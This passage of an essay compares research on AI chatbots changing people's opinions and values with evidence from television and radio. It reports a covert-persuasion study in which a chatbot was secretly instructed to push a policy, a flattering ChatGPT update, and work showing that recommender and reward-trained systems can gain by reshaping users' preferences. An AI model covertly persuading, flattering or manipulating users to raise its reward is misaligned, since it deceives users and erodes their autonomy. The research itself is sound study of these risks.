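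Participants also became more willing to say it was acceptable to seek care or friendship from a chatbot, or to tell it intimate things. These are opinions about how people should live, so they are closer to values than a view on flood barriers is. Where personalisation made a difference to these opinions, it reduced the change. Acceptance of seeking advice or care from chatbots grew less among people whose chatbot remembered them than among people whose chatbot did not.

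Every group in this study used a chatbot, so the changes over the five days may come partly from getting used to the questions or from being in a study. The comparison between the groups is sounder, and it counts against the idea that people change because the chatbot knows them. But the study lasted only five days. A chatbot that had advised a woman for ten years might know which arguments had worked on her before and when she was likely to give in, and no experiment has come close to testing that.

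### Eight weeks of planted arguments

Most of this evidence comes from people who agreed to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly gave its chatbot a political aim and people kept using it as usual. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one would have some information about them from the start.

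After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, the participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. One group kept using the ordinary chatbot. A second used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It argued for the policy to opponents and against it to supporters, but briefly, and only when the subject came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

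Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from zero to 0.069, so the true effect could be zero. A single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on the ballot, covert persuasion would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the overt conversation 21. They compare the covert effect with that of campaign advertisements on how much voters like a candidate, which other researchers have also called small. In this case, weekly use of the chatbot for two months had about as much effect as ordinary political advertising.

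One possible reason is that the message often failed to arrive. Only 60 per cent of the people in the covert group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. If the secret instructions had no effect on the other 40 per cent, the average for the whole group is diluted:

*0.034 = 0.60 × effect on those exposed + 0.40 × 0*

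The effect on each exposed person is then 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side to them. The share of people exposed in this sense was about 51 percentage points higher than in the groups without the instructions, which gives 0.068 SD.

Both figures are well below 0.36 SD. If the 60% who were exposed had moved as much as people did after the overt conversation, the group's average shift would have been about 0.22 SD (0.60 × 0.36), more than six times what the researchers found. Most of the gap must therefore have a cause other than incomplete exposure.

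A likely reason for the weaker covert effect is that the arguments were so short. The chatbot wrote around 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, against 212 in the overt one. A quarter of the words might have a quarter of the effect, which would be 0.09 SD, not far above the diluted figures. The effect may also have faded by the time of the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue in the last 24 hours, the covert group had moved by about 0.10 SD. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded, so repetition did not seem to help.

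The covert group was also slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This bears on whether AI can steer users without their suspecting anything.

Still, this chatbot argued in opposite directions at once, against basic income to 903 people and for it to 519, which no broadcaster can do with one programme. If it had been very persuasive, many individuals could have changed their minds while a poll of the whole group showed little movement, because much of the change would have cancelled out. Canvassers can also say different things at different doors, but that takes far more people. The chatbot therefore gives whoever controls it a new power, even if it persuades each user no better than an advertisement would.

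### An argument and an outlook

Velez and colleagues planted a single policy argument, which appeared in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. They did not test a chatbot with a general outlook that shaped everything it said. Globo's influence was much more like such an outlook. Its soap operas showed small families night after night, in stories about money, love and revenge, without ever arguing that families should be small.

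A chatbot could do something similar without mentioning family size. When users asked about a promotion, a house or a quarrel, it might always treat career and freedom as things to protect and children as a constraint to plan around. Almost any personal question would give it a chance to do this. Velez and colleagues note that a company could try to push users generally to the left or right, and they think outside auditors would find this easier to detect because it would affect so many answers.

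In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots briefly nudged people towards personal interests. This hints that an outlook can influence people even when nobody intends it to.

A shorter trial by Velez and colleagues shows how a slant can affect beliefs and values differently. Before the main study, the same chatbot told some users about the benefits of social media for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The slanted account moved the first group's opinions by 0.17 SD during the trial. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the trial, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

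People in the trial mainly changed their beliefs about facts, such as whether heavy social media use harms the young and whether scientists agree that it does. Their views on banning social media for children under 16 hardly changed. Someone can come to believe a product is less harmful without caring less about children, so this trial is weak evidence of a value change, even for the weeks when the effect was clear.

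### Turning to a chatbot instead of a person

Conversation may have its most distinctive effect on whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), working with OpenAI, randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI, a human or both about personal issues.

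Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5. The results depended heavily on what people had talked about.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

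The people who discussed impersonal matters used the same chatbot just as often and hardly changed, so familiarity with AI alone doesn't explain the result. The group free to talk about anything, which is the closest to ordinary use, moved towards AI nearly as far as the group with personal topics, although its move away from humans was too small to be sure of.

If AI makes people less eager to confide in one another, it does so more directly than television could. A viewer cannot tell a soap opera character about her own divorce and get advice, so television could affect this eagerness only indirectly, by taking up people's evenings.

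It is less clear whether this is a change in values, because the participants may only have learned that the chatbot was a better listener than they had expected. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in belief after people talked to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. Talking to a stranger also made people who had wanted an AI more willing to choose a human in future. People seem to warm to whichever kind of listener they have just tried, so human listeners have this power too, but only AI is available at any hour.

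The month-long study also has weaknesses. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, partly because they left out those who missed surveys or used the chatbot too little. People who talk to a chatbot every day for a month may like it more than most people do. The researchers also asked participants what they would prefer but did not check whether participants called their friends less.

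In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had access to their questionnaires. That exception is another sign that a chatbot's access to personal information is not what draws people away from others.

### Changing moral judgments

The experiment by Teng and colleagues in Hong Kong comes closest to testing values, because the chatbot tried to change how wrong people thought certain acts were. But it had only 53 participants, far fewer than the others. Its design is also a problem, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway (regression to the mean).

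Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the high and low ratings in cases without persuasion. Five minutes later, these ratings had not changed significantly, while those in the persuasion cases had, so the immediate effect seems to be real. Two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had lowered were still down. By then, however, the high ratings in the comparison cases had also fallen, and some were getting closer to the lowered ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

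The comparison cases are also limited because, after rating them, participants chatted only about unrelated things, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Nobody discussed the cases with a person, read an essay about them or thought about them for five minutes, any of which might have moderated an extreme judgment just as well. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence outlasts that of other people, because an earlier study found that conformity to others' opinions wore off within three days. But that study used a different task, and going along with a group is very different from discussing a case for five minutes.

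Participants' views on punishment also changed much less consistently. People whom the chatbot had persuaded to judge an act less harshly did not want to punish it significantly less. A deep change in someone's values would probably affect what they wanted done about the act as well as how they rated it.

### Comparing AI with television

We can learn little about the relative power of AI and television by comparing these figures with television's, and the result depends on which AI experiment one picks. In India, the arrival of cable television was associated with a 0.19 SD rise in women's autonomy. That is more than five times the effect of eight weeks of covert AI persuasion, but about half the effect of one overt conversation with AI.

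One difference is that people were exposed to far less material from the covert chatbot than from television. The chatbot brought up basic income in about two conversations per person, so it wrote each person perhaps 120 words about it over eight weeks. A soap opera has about that much dialogue in a minute, and many viewers in India and Brazil watched for months or years.

The timing of the measurements also differed. Interviewers returned to the Indian villages while people were still watching cable, but researchers followed up with participants in the AI experiments after the persuasion had stopped. Nobody knows how quickly Indian women's views would have changed back if they had lost cable, so the fading of AI's effects does not show that they are shallower than television's.

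Television also reached whole communities, and in India some of the change appeared among women with no set at home. The dilution calculation would therefore be wrong for cable, because it assumes that television had no effect on people who did not watch it. The experiments on AI randomly assigned individuals scattered across a country, who mostly had no contact with one another, so they miss any influence or resistance that spreads from person to person.

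Finally, the studies measured very different outcomes. The Brazilian researchers counted births. Whether to have a child is a decision that affects a person's life for decades, and she would not make it to please an interviewer. The AI experiments mostly recorded answers on a scale, and the most consequential decision in them was what to do with £1. Large effects on survey answers can occur without any effect on behaviour. But an experiment that lasts a few weeks could hardly detect a change in births, so the absence of such a finding is little evidence that AI could not cause one.

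Chatbots can be fairly compared with other media only in short encounters where similar people give their opinion on the same question. In these, a chatbot changes opinions roughly 1.5 times as much as a written message or a short video. On the minimum wage, it may have been more than twice as much. But a medium's total influence is roughly the effect of one encounter multiplied by the number of encounters and the share of the effect that lasts. The number of encounters matters more than a chatbot's 50% advantage in each one, because a person might have two conversations about a policy or ten thousand that share an outlook.

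Learning how years of AI use affect a community would take studies like those of Brazil and India. Those studies relied on television reaching some places long before others, but an AI company can offer a chatbot to much of the world on the same day. Researchers could instead compare places where many people were likely to take up chatbots with places where few were, as Kearney and Levine did for *16 and Pregnant*, but they would face the same doubts about whether the places were already changing at different rates.

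A company could get a cleaner answer by giving randomly chosen towns a chatbot with a slightly different outlook for five years, then comparing how people lived. It would have to hide from the townspeople which outlook their chatbot had, because knowing could affect the result. Few people would agree to that, and a company that did it without asking them would be doing what critics of AI fear.

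## Whether a society can notice and correct the change

A value change that goes wrong does less harm if people notice it and can undo it. Critics of AI think the changes caused by broadcasting were easier to notice and undo, because AI influences people in private and that influence feeds back into the next AI system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make both arguments and call people's interactions with AI "largely private and unobserved".

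It's easy to overestimate how much people noticed such changes in the past. Every viewer in Brazil could see that the families in Globo's soap operas were small, but economists measured the effect on births only decades later. People who watch the same programme can argue about what is in it without knowing how it has changed them.

### Listening together in Rwanda

*Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is a radio soap opera that the organisation La Benevolencija produced in Rwanda ten years after the genocide, in which hate radio had played a part. It follows two communities that quarrel over land and government favours until one attacks the other. A young couple, one from each community, defy their leaders and start a coalition for peace. The characters never mention Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors would not have allowed it.

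Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the programme on 480 people in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo, played four 20-minute episodes and shared drinks with the listeners. Most Rwandans without a radio already listened in groups, so the sessions were close to ordinary listening.

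The programme largely failed to convince people of what it taught. It taught that violence builds up gradually and that bystanders share responsibility for it, but its listeners were no more likely than the health audience to believe either claim. It also taught that ordinary people can become violent, yet in group discussions its listeners blamed "evil people" more often than the health audience did.

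Listeners' sense of how Rwandans behave, and should behave, did change. After a year of *Musekeweya*, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling her children to marry within their own group had about a 40 per cent chance. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. Advice to one's children about marriage is close to a value, even if a mother gives it partly because she thinks her neighbours now accept marriages between groups.

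The listeners also behaved differently. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of cassettes and had to decide who would look after them. Someone usually proposed giving them to the local authority. The six communities that had heard the health programme raised one objection in total, while the six that had heard *Musekeweya* raised seven. Twelve communities is a small sample, but the result suggests that a broadcast can make its audience more willing to voice the disagreement a society needs to correct itself.

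Paluck thinks it mattered that people listened in groups, because they learned how their neighbours reacted to the programme as well as what it said. Listeners called out comments during the episodes, and afterwards the programme took up more than 60 per cent of their conversation. But all 12 communities listened in groups, so the experiment could not show what would have happened if people had listened alone.

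### A loudspeaker and a CD in Mexico

In 2013 a researcher working with UNESCO made that comparison in San Bartolomé Quialana, an Indigenous village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Hills kept part of the village from hearing the loudspeaker on the town hall. One evening the loudspeaker played an hour-long drama about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The researcher also invited randomly chosen households within range to listen together in a cafeteria. Randomly chosen households out of range received the same drama on a CD to play at home, delivered by people who hinted that nobody else had a copy.

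The CD had no discernible effect. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than those who received the CD to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife. The largest difference, about 0.65 standard deviations, was in how far people thought the rest of the village saw such violence as a serious problem.

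The script, which was the same everywhere, told listeners that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. Hearing this alone at home apparently had much less effect than knowing that the neighbours had heard it too. Social scientists call something *common knowledge* when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. A man who dislikes his neighbour's violence may keep quiet if he expects to be the only one who objects. A public broadcast gives him some reason to expect support.

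The experiment has weaknesses. Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria, although others could hear the drama from home. The interviews took place within a few days, too soon to show a lasting change. Whether a household could hear the loudspeaker depended on its location, not on random assignment, though the two parts of the village were otherwise similar. The people invited to the cafeteria also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they now knew how common the problem was.

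If the result holds elsewhere, shared exposure opens an influence to argument but also makes it stronger. The loudspeaker would presumably have worked as well for a drama in which a wise husband beats a foolish wife. Critics who prefer broadcasting to AI because everyone could hear it would then have to accept that this also gave broadcasting much of its power over what people thought acceptable.

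Private conversation has less of this power, though it can still persuade people. Chatbots have changed people's opinions on immigration and the minimum wage in a few minutes, but people can hold an opinion about the minimum wage without their neighbours' support. Customs such as when to marry, or whether to report a violent husband, depend much more on what other people will do.

### What private conversations hide

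A change that happens in private can leave people mistaken about one another. Suppose that half the women in a town come to want two children after years of talking to a chatbot, and each assumes that her neighbours still want five. The town's priest doesn't object because he hasn't seen the change, and a woman who regrets it doesn't find out that others do too. They all know that many people use the chatbot, but not what answers others get. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a similar mistake, in which most people privately reject a norm that they think most others accept.

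However, an AI company may hold a record of every conversation its users have with the AI, even though their neighbours can't see them. Globo never heard what families said about an episode over dinner. Sharma and colleagues could rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude because such records exist. If a company looks for a shift in its users' values and publishes what it finds, people could learn of the change sooner than Brazilians did. They would depend on the company to look, though, and to publish results it may not like.

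Users can also publish their own conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that they mocked it by posting examples online. The company withdrew the update within days. People could expose this fault quickly because it was easy to see in a single answer. If a chatbot slightly favoured careers over children in a thousand conversations about other things, no single answer would show enough bias to be worth posting.

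### Loops that follow an audience

The flattery came partly from a feedback loop, because OpenAI had trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Broadcasting had feedback loops too, since networks counted each programme's viewers and ordered more of whatever had drawn a crowd. Writers of Brazilian soap operas could even change a story to suit its audience, because they wrote much of it while it was on the air. In Globo's *Torre de Babel* (1998), many viewers objected to a lesbian couple, and the writer had both women die in a shopping centre explosion.

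Those viewers noticed an influence they disliked and stopped it, though many people today would say they corrected the wrong thing. When media respond to their audience, people can resist a change in values, but they may do so out of prejudice as easily as good judgment.

Ratings could also help narrow what people wanted, as in the circle Adorno and Horkheimer described. But they recorded little more than who was watching, and a writer with her own opinions had to decide how to respond to the ratings.

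### How the loop works in AI

In AI, the loop has roughly five steps:

1. A company trains a model on text that people have written. The model usually keeps less variety than the text had, as *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) explains, because it reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones.
2. The company trains the model further on people's judgments of its answers, which tends to narrow its range again.
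3. Users ask the model for advice or help with writing, and adopt some of its phrases, arguments and priorities.
4. They write, post and rate answers, partly under its influence.
5. The company uses some of this material to train the next model.

Engineers worry about a related problem called model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models gradually produce text that is less like human writing. A company can reduce that risk by filtering machine-written text out of its training data. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that filtering doesn't help with the loop through people, because a person who has absorbed a chatbot's outlook still writes her sentences herself. The filtered data would contain only human writing, but it would no longer show what people thought independently of AI.

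Retraining on users does not necessarily make them more alike, however. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analysed the loop mathematically for writing style. In one version of their model, each writer ends up with a mixture:

*final style = (1 − c) × own preferred style + c × the model's style*

*c* measures how far writers conform to the AI. For example, one writer might prefer formal phrasing in 20 per cent of sentences and another in 60 per cent, while the AI starts at 80 per cent and *c* is one half.

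| | First writer | Second writer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or starting point | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| End point if the AI never changes | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| End point if the AI is retrained on both writers | 30 | 50 | 40 |

Relying on the same AI halves the gap between the writers, from 40 points to 20, whether or not anyone retrains it. Retraining changes where the writers end up, because it moves the AI from 80 to 40, the average of what the two originally wanted. This kind of loop works against the company's initial slant, much as ratings pulled soap operas back towards their viewers.

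This result assumes that the writers in the model never forget how they would prefer to write, so a preference outside the loop always pulls them back. That assumption may fail for values. A girl who has asked a chatbot for advice since she was eight may have no earlier preference to return to.

Thejaswi and colleagues also found that people may conform more than is good for the group. Each writer gains by sounding clear and professional, but doesn't consider what others lose when everybody sounds the same. Something similar could happen with unpopular opinions. Someone who drops one avoids some conflict, but others then don't hear an objection they might have needed.

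### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that a feedback loop between people and AI could trap a whole population in a false belief. In their model, many people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Each person makes rough measurements and consults an AI, which learns what everyone believes and reports a summary. People treat the summary as independent evidence, but it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. They then report greater confidence to the AI, which includes it in later summaries.

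Each lap of the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence:

*multiplier = number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI*

A trust of 1 means giving another's opinion the same weight as one's own. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in both directions, the multiplier is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. After ten laps, only about an eighth of the echo remains, and new measurements lead people to the truth. With a trust of 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after ten laps the echo is nearly seven times as strong as it was at the start. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the growing echo outweighs them and the group becomes certain of an answer that depends too much on its early errors.

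The threshold is as low as 0.1 because the AI counts 100 users as 100 separate sources. If it averaged them instead, each would get a weight of 1/100 and the multiplier would equal the users' trust in the AI. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the AI more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues warn that the condition need not hold in very large groups, where people give each opinion less weight. The users in the model also never find out that the AI is repeating their beliefs. If they knew, they could discount what it said.

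The model is about facts, and nobody can measure the right number of children to want. The closest equivalent is the experience of living by a value, or of watching a sister or neighbour live by it. That experience could serve the same purpose as the new measurements in the model if people gave it enough weight against what the AI told them.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people and another copy playing an expert who summarised their views. On each of four contested topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group started with varied opinions and ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, and language models may agree with one another more easily than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway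 Cascades* (2026) cites a story-rewriting experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance.

Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 conversations that real users had on a website offering free access to ChatGPT for a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downward after each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model.

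This evidence is suggestive but weak. Over the whole year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5, although both groups were exposed to the supposed loop. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures indicated less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. What people ask a chatbot about is also a poor guide to what they value, since someone may stop asking about abortion because they have made up their mind or because they have an essay due on another topic.

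Even a clear drop would not show that the loop caused it. A new version could make conversations less varied because its makers had changed its style, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say that AI companies are better placed to run proper experiments.

### Systems that gain by changing what people want

A company may also profit if its users change. Recommender systems choose which posts or videos each person sees, usually to keep them clicking. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system trained to keep people clicking over a long period can succeed by making their tastes easier to satisfy.

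They demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes could change. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to please, and a system trained for long-term engagement drove nearly all users towards one of these. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a system that considered only the next click. But its choices scored about zero when judged by the users' original tastes.

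The researchers then trained a system with a penalty for moving people away from their original tastes or from those they would have developed with randomly chosen content. Its score, judged by the original tastes, rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. That drop is about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would willingly accept. The researchers also chose a setting that would reward manipulation, so the experiment shows only that manipulation can happen.

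Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend the argument to chatbots and other AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who awards 100 points for each one after that. After ten rounds the system has gained a net 800 points and Bob is asking for more. Because he won't complain, a company that watches only for complaints will think he is satisfied.

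Holding the system to Bob's original wishes might solve this problem, but it could also discourage changes for the better. If a patient starts out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, a therapy chatbot trained on his first preferences could keep encouraging it when he might otherwise have come to question it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each risked rewarding influence that people would not want, or made the system so cautious that its best option would often be to do nothing.

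It is unclear how far real feeds change people in this way. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials in which recommendations entrenched users' views, and other studies that found no such effect. They say reviews of the research have reached no definite conclusion. During the 2020 American election campaign, Meta let academics give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by its algorithm. Three months later, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed.

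That result counts against a strong, quick effect on individuals, but it barely tests for a feedback loop across a whole society, because the people with the new feed had used the old one for years and most of their friends still did. The posts they saw came from people who had learned what the algorithm rewarded.

### Whether a variety of models helps

Having several different models might help if the problem is that everyone relies on one. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with small language models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models and had the models produce new text. They then pooled the new text, divided it among the models for training, and repeated this ten times. After every round, they measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia text.

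A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it soon deteriorated. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best. The ideal number of models grew with more rounds, reaching 16 when the models were larger. Hodel and West suggest that models trained on different material correct one another's errors, since a model can still learn from text that is no longer useful to the model that wrote it. Adding 10 per cent of real text in each round narrowed the differences but did not remove the advantage of variety.

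These models had no users, and predicting an encyclopedia is very different from deciding how to live. The result also depends on the models being different, and models from separate companies may still be similar. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites research in which the narrowing of models' output compounded across providers. Hodel and West propose that governments monitor how similar the leading models are and subsidise models that serve minority communities or draw on less common material, as some governments already protect different kinds of bank.

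Variety among models also corrects little if each person consults only one. A Catholic chatbot and a socialist one could coexist for decades without the users of either hearing an objection to its views. Personalised models have the same weakness. They can keep people different from one another in the mathematical analysis by Thejaswi and colleagues, but Qiu and colleagues warn that they may replace one large echo chamber with millions of small ones. The Rwandan villagers had only one programme, but they listened to it with people who might disagree.

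### How to tell whether the loop blocks correction

Both old and new media have feedback loops that adapt to what audiences want and others that narrow what they want. Complaints led to changes in both *Torre de Babel* and ChatGPT. Film studios cultivated the tastes they later served, and a recommender system could do this more precisely. Adapting to what people want helps them correct a mistake as long as some of what they want comes from outside the loop. Narrowing what people want makes correction less likely because fewer of them would object.

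A narrower range of opinion does not by itself show that correction has failed. If nearly everybody came to reject wife-beating, opinion would narrow, but few people would object. To establish that the loop blocks correction, researchers would have to find a change that people had good reason to reverse and show that the loop kept them from reversing it.

An AI company could test this with volunteers who knew that their chatbots might differ. Two groups would start with the same chatbot. Every few months, the company would retrain one group's chatbot on that group's messages and ratings, and the other group's on material from people who seldom use AI. After a year or two, both groups would receive the same good evidence against some advice the chatbots had been giving, such as evidence that most people who followed it regretted it. If the first group and its chatbot took longer to change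 course than the second group, and took longer still after each further round of training, the loop would be slowing correction. If both groups changed course equally fast, that would be evidence against the claim that it does, even if the first group's opinions had become more alike.

Researchers could test separately whether outsiders would notice a slant. A company could give auditors several chatbots, one with a slight slant towards careers over children, and count the conversations they needed to find it. If they found it easily with ordinary access, the privacy of individual conversations would matter less, because a newspaper could report the slant and people could argue about it in public.

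As a simpler check, a company could ask users six months later whether they still approve of the advice, and train the next model on those answers as well as on their initial ratings. Some users who sent romantic messages drafted by Claude came to regret it, which initial ratings alone would not show.
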